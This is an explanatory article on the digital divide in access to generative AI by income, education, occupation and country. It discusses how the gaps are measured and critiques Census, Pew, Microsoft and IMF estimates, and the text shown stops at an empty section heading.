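# The digital divide in access to AI and advanced computing, by income and class

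## What a digital divide is and how it is measured

A digital divide is a systematic difference between social groups in access to digital technology, in use of it, or in what they gain from it. Differences between individuals count as a divide only when they correlate with income, education, race, age or some other social position. In the 1990s, the term referred to personal computers and the internet. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also studied divides in generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, code, images or other content on request.

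### From telephones to chatbots

The idea of a digital divide grew out of American telephone policy. The government's goal was "universal service", affordable telephone service for everyone, and officials tracked it by the share of households with a telephone. In *Falling Through the Net* (1995), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) extended the count to computers and modems. It found that 4.5% of rural households with incomes below $10,000 had a computer, and it called people without the equipment information "have nots". NTIA put "digital divide" in the subtitle of its follow-up report, *Falling Through the Net II* (1998). The Dutch communication scholar van Dijk (2006), in *Digital divide research, achievements and shortcomings*, dates the first official use of the term to 1999, but NTIA had already used it in that 1998 subtitle.

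By 2000, 41.5% of US households were online, and a yes-or-no count of access was starting to look crude. DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001), in *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'*, compared the internet to schooling. Education scholars had first counted who attended high school and college, but once most people did, they studied who got into college-preparatory classes and elite universities. DiMaggio and Hargittai expected a similar shift for the internet and named five things that would still differ among people who were online: equipment, autonomy (the freedom to use the internet when and how they liked), skill, the help they could call on, and the purposes they used it for.

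Researchers now usually distinguish three levels of digital divide. The first-level divide concerns whether people have and use the technology at all. For AI, it separates households where someone has used a chatbot from those where no one has.

The second-level divide concerns how people use technology and how skilled they are at it. The term comes from Hargittai's *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), which gave search tasks to a random sample of internet users in a suburban American county and found large differences in whether they could find things and how long they took. In an example from AI, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults. Among those who used chatbots, people with some AI training were more likely to use them for learning and creating content. Training made no difference to whether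 people used them for companionship or for looking things up.

The third-level divide is the difference in how much people benefit from a technology. The phrase goes back at least to a 2011 paper by Wei and colleagues, cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026). In *The third-level digital divide*, Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) applied it to the tangible outcomes of being online, and found that people of higher social status got more out of the internet without using it more extensively. With AI, two people might each save two hours a week using a chatbot, but the salaried one goes home early while the hourly worker loses two hours' pay.

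In van Dijk's model, a person first wants a technology, then gets it, then becomes able to use it, and then actually uses it. The process starts again, wholly or in part, with each innovation, so a society goes through these levels more than once. This is roughly what happened with AI, and surveys in 2025 again measured who had used it, which is the oldest question in the field.

### Four ways to measure one gap

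In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked a sample of adults whether anyone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists*, found that 39.2% of those with household incomes below about $25,000 said yes, compared with 76.3% of those at $150,000 or more, a gap of 37.1 percentage points.

The point gap is the difference between the two groups' rates, 37.1 percentage points. For every 100 households in each group, about 37 more of the rich ones use AI. Programme planners need this figure because it converts directly into a number of households. But it doesn't show what share of each group uses AI. A gap of 37 points could separate 3% from 40%, or 60% from 97%.

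The richest households are about 1.95 times as likely to use AI as the poorest. The ratio is different when non-users are compared. In the poorest group, 60.8% do not use AI, compared with 23.7% in the richest, so the poorest are about 2.6 times as likely to be non-users. Advocates can choose whichever ratio better suits their case. The maximum possible ratio of users also falls as a technology spreads. Once more than 50% of the poorer group uses it, no other group can be twice as likely to do so.

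The odds ratio gets round both problems. A group's odds are its users divided by its non-users. For the poorest households that is 39.2 / 60.8, or 0.64, and for the richest 76.3 / 23.7, or 3.22. Dividing one by the other gives almost exactly 5. Counting non-users instead gives one fifth, which is the same gap seen from the other side, and there is no ceiling. The cost is that hardly anyone reads it correctly. An odds ratio of 5 does not mean "five times as likely", and it fits almost any number of people, as these three cases show (the middle row is the Census example, the other two are invented):

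| Use in poorer group | Use in richer group | Point gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 39.2% | 76.3% | 37.1 | 1.95 | 5 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 | 1.09 | 5 |

If the odds ratio between two income groups stayed at 5 while a technology spread from almost nobody to almost everybody, the percentage-point gap in adoption would grow and then shrink, and the ratio of their adoption rates would fall from nearly 5 to nearly 1. A claim that a divide is widening or narrowing therefore means little without the measure used.

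The choice between measuring a gap in percentage points and measuring it as a ratio has caused confusion from the start. In 1998 NTIA reported that computer ownership had grown most among minority households since 1994, but also that the gap between White and Black households had widened from 16.8 to 21.5 points. Both statements can be true only if "most" refers to growth relative to a low starting level. More recently, *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (Watanabe, 2026) compared AI use in European countries in 2025 with internet use in the year when it was at about the same overall level. In Malta, 71.5% of people with high education and 14.9% of those with low education used generative AI, compared with 91.6% and 28.4% for the internet in 2007. The AI gap is smaller in percentage points (56.6 against 63.2) but larger as a ratio (4.8 against 3.2).

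The fourth measure is the time lag, which is how long one group takes to reach a level that another has already reached. In October 1997, 50.3% of urban households with incomes above $75,000 were online. In 2000, 41.5% of all American households were online, and at the pace of those years they needed about another year to reach 50.3%. A lag of three or four years is much milder than a lag of twenty, even if the gap in percentage points is the same on the day of the survey. Calculating a lag requires repeated surveys with the same question, so it can't be done with the June 2025 figures. The measure also assumes that the group behind will eventually catch up.

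All four measures depend on what the survey counts as use. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that in March 2026 about 55% of American workers said they had used AI for at least one of eleven tasks on the job. But 30% of those users had not used it in the previous week, so counting only last-week use lowers adoption to roughly 39%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and around a quarter do so daily. Pew changed its wording that year, having previously asked whether people had "ever used" one, so the rise it reports since 2024 calls for some caution.

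### Income, education, occupation and wealth

Socioeconomic status is a person's position by income, wealth, education and occupation. Income is what a household takes in over a year, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. In surveys, education normally means the highest level completed. Because the four often go together, writers mistakenly use one in place of another.

In 1995 NTIA found low computer ownership among the poor, the less educated and minorities, but conceded that it was not clear whether these were the same people. DiMaggio and Hargittai argued that such statuses are only moderately correlated, and that this shapes how a technology spreads. The first users tend to be privileged in every respect, but there are few such people. White-collar workers, for example, far outnumber high-income, white, male, white-collar college graduates in cities. As use grows, it therefore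 reaches people who are advantaged in some respects and disadvantaged in others, and the choice of measure presumably starts to matter most at that stage.

In the United States, the gap in AI use between top and bottom is almost the same size by education as by income. By education, 79.7% of those with a graduate degree reported using AI, against 41.9% of those with no college, a difference of 37.8 points. Ford and Ford then compared people who were alike in age, sex, race, place and telework. Among those who also had similar education, the income gap fell to 20.9 points. Income made no detectable difference below $50,000, a range that covers about a third of the sample, but use jumped by about 15 points above that line. Among those who also had similar incomes, the education gap fell only to 25.8 points, and use rose at every step from no college to a graduate degree. An official who looked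 only at income would therefore miss differences by education within the bottom third.

I would not call either the adjusted or the unadjusted figure the real one, because they measure different things.

The raw gap is the difference in AI use between richer and poorer people, and the adjusted gap is the difference that remains when comparing people with the same schooling. Because poor people so often have less schooling, the adjusted gap leaves out part of what being poor involves.

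Savoldi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Italy, but they surveyed volunteers, most of them graduates, so their figures surely overstate use in the country as a whole. About 85% of graduates had used a chatbot in the past year, compared with 71% of the others. The survey recorded socioeconomic status separately, and use was 78% in the lower group, 79% in the middle and 86% in the higher, so comparing only the lower and middle groups would show almost no divide.

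Comparisons by education depend on the ages surveyed and how education levels are grouped. In Czechia, Watanabe found that 47.2% of people with low completed education used generative AI, compared with 35.4% of the whole population. This is probably because the survey starts at age 16, so the low-education group includes many teenagers who are still at school, alongside older adults who left early. In a Census survey, Ford and Ford put everyone without college in one group, at 41.9%. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* splits that group in the same survey and gives 29.6% for people who never finished high school.

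Occupation and wealth get much less attention. Ford and Ford had no measure of wealth, and their only indication of occupation was whether people teleworked. Teleworkers were 12.7 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar people. An income band therefore groups together a retired couple who own their house, a student with rich parents and a cleaner with debts.

### Three hard cases

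A gap in use is not enough to show who is disadvantaged, because that also depends on what should be equal. Van Dijk takes the question "Equality of what?" from the economist Amartya Sen and finds ten answers to it in research on digital divides, including opportunities, resources, power and skills. Writers who disagree about who is disadvantaged have often just answered Sen's question differently.

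Some people could use AI but choose not to. In the internet's early years, van Dijk called people who made the same choice about the internet "want-nots". They included older managers who had their secretaries do the emailing and searching, and who would hardly be considered deprived. If equality means equal opportunity, freely declining to use a technology is not a disadvantage. Ford and Ford found that 32.4% of non-users who gave a clear answer had actively opted out of AI, and that opting out was nearly unrelated to income or education.

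That last finding covers only non-users, who are much more common in poor households. If the same third of non-users opted out in both groups, then about 20 in every 100 of the poorest households and 8 in every 100 of the richest have decided against using AI. Another 41 of the poorest and 16 of the richest do not use it but never decided against it. Refusal would therefore account for perhaps a third of the 37-point gap.

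Refusing a technology is not always a free choice. Van Dijk (2013), in *A Theory of the Digital Divide*, objects to accounts that blame unequal access on individuals' lack of motivation. Around 2000, half of the people without internet in several surveys said they would refuse it, and their reasons included lack of money and lack of skill. Those refusals were evidently not settled convictions, since by 2012, according to van Dijk in *Digital Divide*, 96% of the Dutch population wanted access. Savoldi and colleagues, who recast the first-level divide as a "willingness divide", likewise found that 40% cited lack of competence as an obstacle to taking up chatbots. Refusing AI for lack of money or skill should therefore count as a disadvantage, while refusing it on principle should not, but a survey question about opting out cannot distinguish the two.

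In any measure of adoption, someone who has only a free chatbot on a phone counts the same as a programmer who pays for the best model available. Some people find that acceptable. In 2000 the policy analyst Benjamin Compaine argued from the history of the telephone that the market and existing programmes were already delivering universal internet access, and that new laws were unnecessary. DiMaggio and Hargittai replied that even telephone access had varied in quality, since many early subscribers shared a party line and could not talk in private. They expected that people with poor equipment would be unable to do some things, and would find the experience so frustrating that they practised less and learned less.

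They offered this as a hypothesis, and it does not mean that every free user is disadvantaged. A free user who wants a recipe loses nothing, but if someone reaches a usage limit halfway through checking a long tenancy agreement, it seems right to call that a disadvantage in quality. Surveys rarely count free users separately. In March 2026, the polling firm Ipsos found that half of Americans who use AI for work rely solely on personal subscriptions or free access, a category that combines people who pay with people who do not.

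The third person has AI only at work, through an employer. According to Ipsos, a third of those using AI for work have an employer-provided service. They are better off than people with no access, and some of the benefit may extend beyond work. DiMaggio and Hargittai imagined a rural office worker who learns the internet on the job and then helps her family get online. But their idea of autonomy also fits this case closely, because the employer decides what the tool is for and may monitor its use. They expected higher-ranking workers to have more freedom to use the technology.

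People disagree about how to classify someone who has a good AI service only through work because they define inequality differently. If inequality is a matter of individuals and their attributes, this person counts as a user, and no further distinction is needed. Van Dijk prefers a relational view, taken from the sociologist Charles Tilly, in which inequality lies between positions, such as managers and the people they manage, and the group that is ahead adopts a technology first and hoards the opportunities. On that view, access through a job is an advantage that belongs to the job. While employed, the worker is disadvantaged only in comparison with someone who also has a good service at home. A worker who is laid off becomes disadvantaged just when help with job applications would be most useful.

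## Internet connections, devices and the gap between rich and poor countries

A chatbot runs in a data centre. The user's phone or laptop only sends the question and displays the answer, so an old device is often enough. The user also needs electricity, an internet connection and money for data. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the "Global North" and "Global South", roughly the developed and developing countries. In the North, 98.1% of people have electricity, 90.1% have internet access and 70.1% have basic digital skills. In the South, the figures are 88.9%, 65.7% and 48.2%. The South's electricity figure probably overstates access, since a house can be connected to the grid and still lose power every evening.

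### What a cheap phone can do

Typed chat with an AI uses very little data. A question and an answer of several hundred words come to a few kilobytes. Even if the app's overhead brings that to 100 kilobytes, fifty exchanges a day would use about 150 megabytes a month. According to the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), the average mobile broadband subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones, so typed chat fits easily into either. Live video uses very roughly a gigabyte an hour, so three or four hours would use up the low-income average.

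| Task | On a cheap phone | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, translating, drafting a letter | Works | Very little data, and patience with a small keyboard |
| Asking about a photo of a form or a sick plant | Usually works | A decent camera and a few megabytes per picture |
| Talking aloud with a chatbot | Works if the connection is steady | A signal that doesn't drop out |
| Showing it live video | Works badly | A fast line and a lot of data |
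| Editing spreadsheets or long documents, writing software | Barely practical | A computer with a keyboard and a large screen |
| Running a capable model offline | Not possible | An expensive computer and a download of many gigabytes |

People who want AI only for the uses in the first few rows of the table lose little by not having a computer. But the use of AI in software development, near the bottom of the table, has grown rapidly. Microsoft counted 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025, and 2.3 million in March 2026. Very few of these can have come from people whose only device is a cheap phone.

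### Two billion people offline

ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, which leaves 2 billion offline. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries.

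Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population is covered by at least a 3G network, so only about 250 million people are out of range. The other 1.75 billion or so people who are offline could connect where they live but don't, perhaps because they have no phone, can't afford data, can't read well or see no use for it. Building more masts would not get most of them online, but it would improve connection quality, where the gap between rich and poor countries is even wider. 5G networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones.

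The UN's target is for basic broadband to cost no more than 2% of monthly gross national income per head, roughly a country's average income. The median price of a mobile data package is now 1.2% worldwide, but 6.1% in the poorest countries, which the UN calls "least developed". That is about three times the target. Three in ten economies miss the target for both mobile and fixed broadband.

Because the UN's target is based on average income, it can hide differences between classes. If average income in a country is $100 a month and a data package costs $6.10, someone living on $40 a month would have to spend 15% of their income to get online. In a rich country the target is so loose that it is nearly useless, since many residents may be unable to afford a connection even when the country meets it. If national income is $80,000 a head, 2% comes to $133 a month. Broadband at that price would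 meet the target but take 6.4% of the income of someone on $25,000 a year.

### Missing computers in a rich country

Nearly 33 million people in the United States, about one in ten, have no computer, according to *To Win the AI Race, America Must Close the Digital Divide*, an opinion piece from the Washington think tank New America. It cites Pew figures that 22 million Americans over 65 and 22% of people with disabilities have no internet connection. When schools closed in March 2020, 30% of students lacked the connection or devices to keep learning from home. The piece also criticises the federal government for halting or cutting funds meant to get people online.

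Too few Americans lack a computer to account for most of those who don't use AI. Pew found that about half of US adults use chatbots, so roughly 130 million adults do not. Even if all 33 million people without a computer were adults who would start using AI once they got one, they would make up only about a quarter of non-users. The true share is surely lower, because some of the 33 million are children, some already use AI on a phone, and some don't want it.

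New America does not break its total down by income, and computers have been less common in poor households ever since NTIA began counting them. The lack of a computer may therefore explain much more among the poorest Americans than in the country as a whole.

### How Microsoft estimates AI use by country

Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing countries. The gap had widened by 1.5 points since the second half of 2025. The figures rose to 28.8% and 16.2% in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update.

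| Period | North | South | Point gap | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

In the first quarter, AI use rose by 2.8 percentage points in the Global North and 1.3 points in the Global South, which fits Microsoft's description of adoption growing more than twice as fast in the North. Relative to where each started, however, use grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. Over the whole year, the gap in percentage points grew by more than a quarter, while the ratio between the two rates hardly changed. Use in developing countries is growing from a lower base at nearly the same relative pace, so they are not catching up, but Microsoft's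 description of the North as "pulling further ahead" is a bit strong.

These findings depend on how Microsoft calculates the percentages. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Microsoft starts with the usage logs that Windows computers send it and calculates the share of Windows users who visit AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, excluding people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month. Where few users agree to share their logs, notably in parts of Europe, it blends the local figure with the world average.

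They then multiply by a factor for how many people have a PC or tablet. To add phones, they apply each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. Finally, they subtract an estimate of how many people use AI on both kinds of device, to avoid counting them twice.

Two hypothetical countries show how much the later steps matter. In each, 25% of Windows users use AI. The richer country has a device factor of 0.9, so 22.5% of its people use AI on a computer. Its mobile traffic is 0.6 times its desktop traffic, so 13.5% use AI on a phone. Subtracting a 3-point overlap gives a total of 33%. The poorer country has a device factor of 0.3 and mobile traffic 1.5 times its desktop traffic, so 7.5% of its people use AI on a computer and 11.3% on a phone, or 18% in total after subtracting the overlap.

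Windows users behave identically in the two countries, yet the estimates are 33% and 18%, a gap about as large in relative terms as the one Microsoft reports between North and South. Because the calculation includes device ownership, the result isn't independent evidence that a lack of devices holds poor countries back. The same problem affects the close match that Misra and colleagues find between AI use and national income per head (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect), since part of it is simply a correlation between income and computer ownership.

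The weakest step in the estimate is the one that accounts for phone use. Misra and colleagues assume that people split their AI use between phone and computer the same way they split their other browsing, and they concede that this is hard to check. A family in Lagos with one phone and no computer does not appear in the Windows logs, so the estimate includes it only through the ratio of phone to computer traffic.

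The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), an AFP report, also notes that the logs only partly cover Apple devices and that Microsoft lacks consolidated data for Russia, Iran and China. Microsoft's figure for the United States is 31.3%, well below Pew's estimate of half of adults, so Microsoft's figures may be too low in general. Only very large errors could put the South ahead of the North, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

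### Who gets the value inside a poor country

An average of 15% could mean that some people in every class use AI, or that nearly everyone in a small elite does. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, try to distinguish these cases with an "AI concentration index". Their latest data come from a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in February 2026. They calculate the index for each country in four steps.

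1. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a work task, such as modifying a program, and each task belongs to an occupation. Fan and Nguyen sort the occupations into nine broad groups, such as clerical workers, professionals and managers.
2. They multiply the number of conversations on each task by the hours AI saves. Claude itself estimates those hours: modifying software takes 3.54 hours without AI and about 18 minutes with it. Adding up the tasks gives each group's share of all the time saved, *g*.
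3. They line up the nine groups from worst paid to best paid, using that country's own wages. Each group has a share of employment, *e*, and a position in the line, *R*, which runs from 0 to 1 and marks the middle of the group.
4. They combine the three numbers:

Index = (2 / μ) × Σ *g* × *e* × (*R* − ½), where μ = Σ *g* × *e*

Time savings among the lower-paid half of the workforce lower the index, and savings among the higher-paid half raise it. The index is zero if each group's share of the time saved by AI matches its share of employment, and it approaches 1 if all the savings go to a tiny group at the top. High-income countries average between 0.4 and 0.5. The index is 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India, 0.98 in Tanzania, and close to 1 in Uganda and Cambodia. Fan and Nguyen conclude that virtually all the value of AI use in developing economies comes from a small group of professionals, who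 make up fewer than 5% of workers in Tanzania.

It would be easy to infer that AI has spread through all classes in rich countries. The figures behind the American score of 0.49 suggest otherwise:

| US occupation groups, from lowest to highest paid | Share of workers | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Six lowest-paid groups | 47.7% | 10.7% |
| Technicians | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| Professionals | 23.2% | 83.6% |
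| Managers | 11.7% | 5.7% |

The figure for technicians is zero because the US job classification counts many of them as professionals. Even so, American professionals get 84% of the time saved. If they got all of it, the index would be 2 × (0.767 − 0.5), or 0.53, because the middle of their group is at 0.767 in the line. That is barely higher than the current index. The US index cannot rise much above 0.53 as long as professionals do most of the AI-assisted work, because there are so many of them and a large group of managers earns even more. In Tanzania the same pattern gives an index close to 1 because there are so few professionals.

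The index therefore largely measures how small a country's professional class is. American cleaners and labourers hardly use AI either. The lowest-paid group makes up 10.5% of US workers and gets 0.1% of the time saved. Fan and Nguyen adapted the index from the standard one in health economics, but their formula counts employment one more time. The standard version would give the United States about 0.44.

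Access to AI can also differ by class within poor countries. An accountant in Dar es Salaam probably has a laptop, an office connection, good English and work that a chatbot is good at. A farmer two hours away may have none of these. The accountant's access to AI is probably closer to that of an accountant in Chicago than to the farmer's. A government that celebrates rising national AI use could be overlooking that the increase is limited to a twentieth of its workforce.

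It is unclear how far to trust the "enclave" finding, because the labels describe the task and not the person. Helping a student with coursework counts as an education task, and so as professional work, whatever the student's family background. A shopkeeper who repairs her own website would count under software. The enclave employs fewer than 10% of workers in India and Kenya, while Microsoft estimates that 15.4% of all working-age people in the developing world use AI. Unless that estimate is far too high, many users are not professionals, and students seem the most likely group.

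Scores near 1 may also partly reflect privacy rules. Anthropic withholds data on any task with too few conversations in a given country, so where Claude has few users, mostly common tasks such as coding remain. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen followed through three waves of data, all remaining conversations fell into a single occupation group.

The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, up from 32 of 108 in the previous three months. Fan and Nguyen interpret this as AI spreading to lower-paid work. They may be right, but the index could also fall without any change in people's habits, because more of the rare tasks pass the privacy threshold as Claude gains users in a country.

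### Is connection still the main barrier?

Lack of internet access is clearly the main barrier to using AI in low-income countries, where 68% of people are offline and cannot use a chatbot without someone else's help. The developing world as a whole is much better connected, so it is less clear whether access is the main barrier there.

According to Microsoft's figures, 65.7% of people in the South have internet access and 15.4% use AI, so about 23 in every 100 connected people use it, compared with 31 in the North. If the South had the North's 90.1% access, and the newly connected took up AI at the same rate as those already online, AI use there would rise to roughly 21%, closing a little under half of the 12-point gap. This estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and to have had less schooling than those already online.

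The rest of the gap must come from what happens after people connect. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) put the number of people without the basics for using AI at nearly four billion, about twice as many as ITU counts as offline. The World Bank devoted its *World Development Report 2026* to AI, and *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026) lists the preconditions that the Bank finds lacking in developing countries: reliable electricity, internet access, data systems, skills and institutions. Only the first two concern getting online. A clinic with a fast connection but paper records, for example, can't ask an AI system which children have missed a vaccination.

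A shortage of suitable jobs explains only part of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could raise productivity in more than 16% of jobs in developing economies and more than 18% in advanced ones, yet actual use is almost 1.8 times as high in the North. In a country like Tanzania, far fewer than 16% of workers belong to the professional class, so AI could presumably help many people there who do not use it for work now. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI" for them, meaning cheap tools that do one task in the local language.

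Fan and Nguyen provide some evidence that connection is not enough. They compared 86 countries, holding income, regulation, inequality and several other factors constant, and found no detectable link between the share of people online and the value of AI use relative to GDP. Where more people were online, the gains were slightly more concentrated among the well paid, perhaps because connections had reached the wider population without changing which occupations used AI. With so few countries, and internet use so closely tied to income, this can't establish that connection doesn't matter, but it does count against the idea that AI use spreads down the wage scale by itself once people are online.

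Better internet connections do not remove language barriers to using AI. The 2025 Microsoft report found lower adoption in countries whose languages AI handles poorly, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. The clearest example is South Korea, a rich country where almost everyone was already online. The estimated share of AI users there rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft links the jump to GPT-5, an OpenAI model that was much better in Korean than its predecessors. Other things also changed in those months, but broadband did not suddenly improve.

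Differences among rich countries also suggest that internet access does not fully explain AI use. Microsoft estimates AI use in early 2026 at 48.6% in Norway, 37.3% in Canada and 31.3% in the United States, while internet use in high-income countries averages 93%. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* also finds wide variation between American states and counties. Poor rural connections may explain some of that variation, but they can hardly explain why the United States, which leads the world in building AI, ranks 21st in using it. For most people in rich countries, the obstacle to using AI is now something other than an internet connection. Exceptions include the 22 million older Americans who do not have one.

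## Who uses AI, by income, education and occupation

Even among Americans with a good internet connection, income, education and occupation strongly predict who uses AI. The most detailed evidence comes from the Census Bureau's survey of June 2025, published in April 2026. The survey is still experimental and sampled about 30,000 households, according to the bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). The public file contains 7,485 responses. Ford and Ford analysed the 7,209 complete ones for the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington.

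### The Census figures

Overall, 57.1% of respondents reported using AI. In the table below, the third column shows each group's lead over the lowest group in percentage points, and the fourth shows that lead after Ford and Ford's adjustments.

| Group | Use AI | Lead over lowest group | Adjusted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 39.2% | – | – |
| $25,000 to $34,999 | 42.9% | 3.7 | 3.9 (not detectable) |
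| $35,000 to $49,999 | 44.9% | 5.7 | 5.0 (not detectable) |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 56.7% | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 59.2% | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 66.4% | 27.2 | 16.0 |
| $150,000 or more | 76.3% | 37.1 | 20.9 |
| No college | 41.9% | – | – |
| Some college | 55.4% | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Bachelor's degree | 70.6% | 28.7 | 14.7 |
| Graduate degree | 79.7% | 37.8 | 25.8 |

These rates measure whether anyone in the household uses AI, but the education figures refer to the person who answered. A cleaner who answers the survey and has never used a chatbot counts as a user if her son uses one for homework. If each adult in a couple had an independent 50% chance of using AI, 75% of couples would report household use.

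In the Census data, 62.1% of people in their fifties reported AI use. In a Pew survey eight months later, which asked people only about their own use of chatbots, the figure for ages 50 to 64 was 42%. Part of the difference comes from Pew's narrower definition, but some probably comes from Census respondents reporting use by teenagers and students living at home.

The household question may also exaggerate the effect of income. A household of two people who earn $80,000 each is in the top income band, two bands above someone who lives alone on $80,000, but it also has two people who might use AI instead of one.

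Ford and Ford did not adjust for household size, so some of the apparent effect of income could be due to having more people at home.

### What controlling for education does

A hypothetical example shows why the adjusted leads are smaller. Suppose that 60% of rich people and 20% of poor people are graduates, and that 75% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates use AI, whatever their income. Then 63% of the rich and 51% of the poor use AI, a gap of 12 points. Controlling for education means comparing rich and poor people with the same level of education, and in this example they use AI at the same rate.

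Ford and Ford make it for many characteristics at once, with a logit regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that a respondent reports AI use, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each *x* is 1 if the respondent belongs to a certain group, such as people with a bachelor's degree, and 0 otherwise. The regression finds the values of *b* that best fit the data. The usual way to convert these to percentage points is to calculate each respondent's probability of use as if they were in the bottom income band, then as if they were in the top one, with everything else about them unchanged. The average difference is 20.9 points.

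Income and education both predict adoption, and neither is just a stand-in for the other. It is less clear which matters more, because the margins of error imply overlapping ranges of roughly 13 to 29 points for the top income band and 20 to 31 points for a graduate degree.

The regression does not show that a pay rise would make anyone use AI. Ford and Ford had no data on occupation, and a lawyer and a shop manager with the same degree and salary may have very different uses for a chatbot. They also controlled for telework, which partly results from having the kind of job that pays well, so the control removes some of the effect of income and education. Causation could also run the other way in a few cases, if being good with AI helps people earn more.

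Ford and Ford then counted how many of seven purposes each of the 4,564 AI users ticked, such as finding facts, brainstorming or schoolwork. The average was 2.4. Users with a bachelor's degree ticked about 19% more purposes than those with no college education, and users with a graduate degree ticked about 23% more. Income made little difference, and only the top income band was clearly ahead of the bottom one, by about 15%.

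This result is weaker than it looks. The estimate for incomes of $75,000 to $99,999 is 5% more purposes, but the margin of error runs from about 13% fewer to 23% more, which includes an effect as large as that of a bachelor's degree. The count also doesn't measure how much people use AI, so a programmer who uses it all day but only for work gets a score of one.

Ford and Ford conclude that the AI divide is a problem of human capital and not of access. Their data can't really rule out a problem of access, because the survey was online and the people with the worst access were the least likely to answer it.

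### Surveys that ask about individuals

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 49% used chatbots. The share was 41% among people with lower incomes, 49% among those with middle incomes and 66% among those with upper incomes. The 25-point gap between the lower and upper groups is smaller than the 37-point gap in the Census survey, but Pew's income groups are much broader. Combining the Census bands into people below $50,000 and people above $100,000, each about a third of the sample, gives rates of 41% and 72%, a gap of about 30 points. The two surveys therefore agree fairly well on the size of the income gap, although their questions differed.

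Pew's table of chatbot use has no breakdown by education. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that 49.0% of people with high education used generative AI in 2025, compared with 25.7% and 22.3% in the two lower groups. Those two groups may be so close because the least educated group includes teenagers who are still at school, as it does in Czechia.

### Occupations

AI use differs far more between occupations than between income bands. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked workers for their exact occupation and whether they used generative AI for their job.

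| Occupation | Use generative AI at work |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Personal financial advisors | 79.7% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 14.8% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 11.3% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
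| Animal caretakers | 5.3% |

Bick and colleagues included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, so some of these rates are based on few people. This makes the exact order of the occupations with the highest and lowest rates unreliable, but the overall ranking was similar from one survey round to the next.

Gallup's regular polls of employees provide newer figures, but by industry rather than occupation. In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Industry is a poor guide to class, because a bank employs cleaners and tellers as well as analysts. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, also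 from Gallup, that workers who use AI are more likely to have good jobs already.

AI use at work also rises with education. In March 2026, the Census Bureau found that 46% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 25% of those with some college and 16% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among people who used AI at work, the differences were smaller: 75% of graduates and 59% of the least educated group had used it on at least one day in the past week.

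### What home computers record

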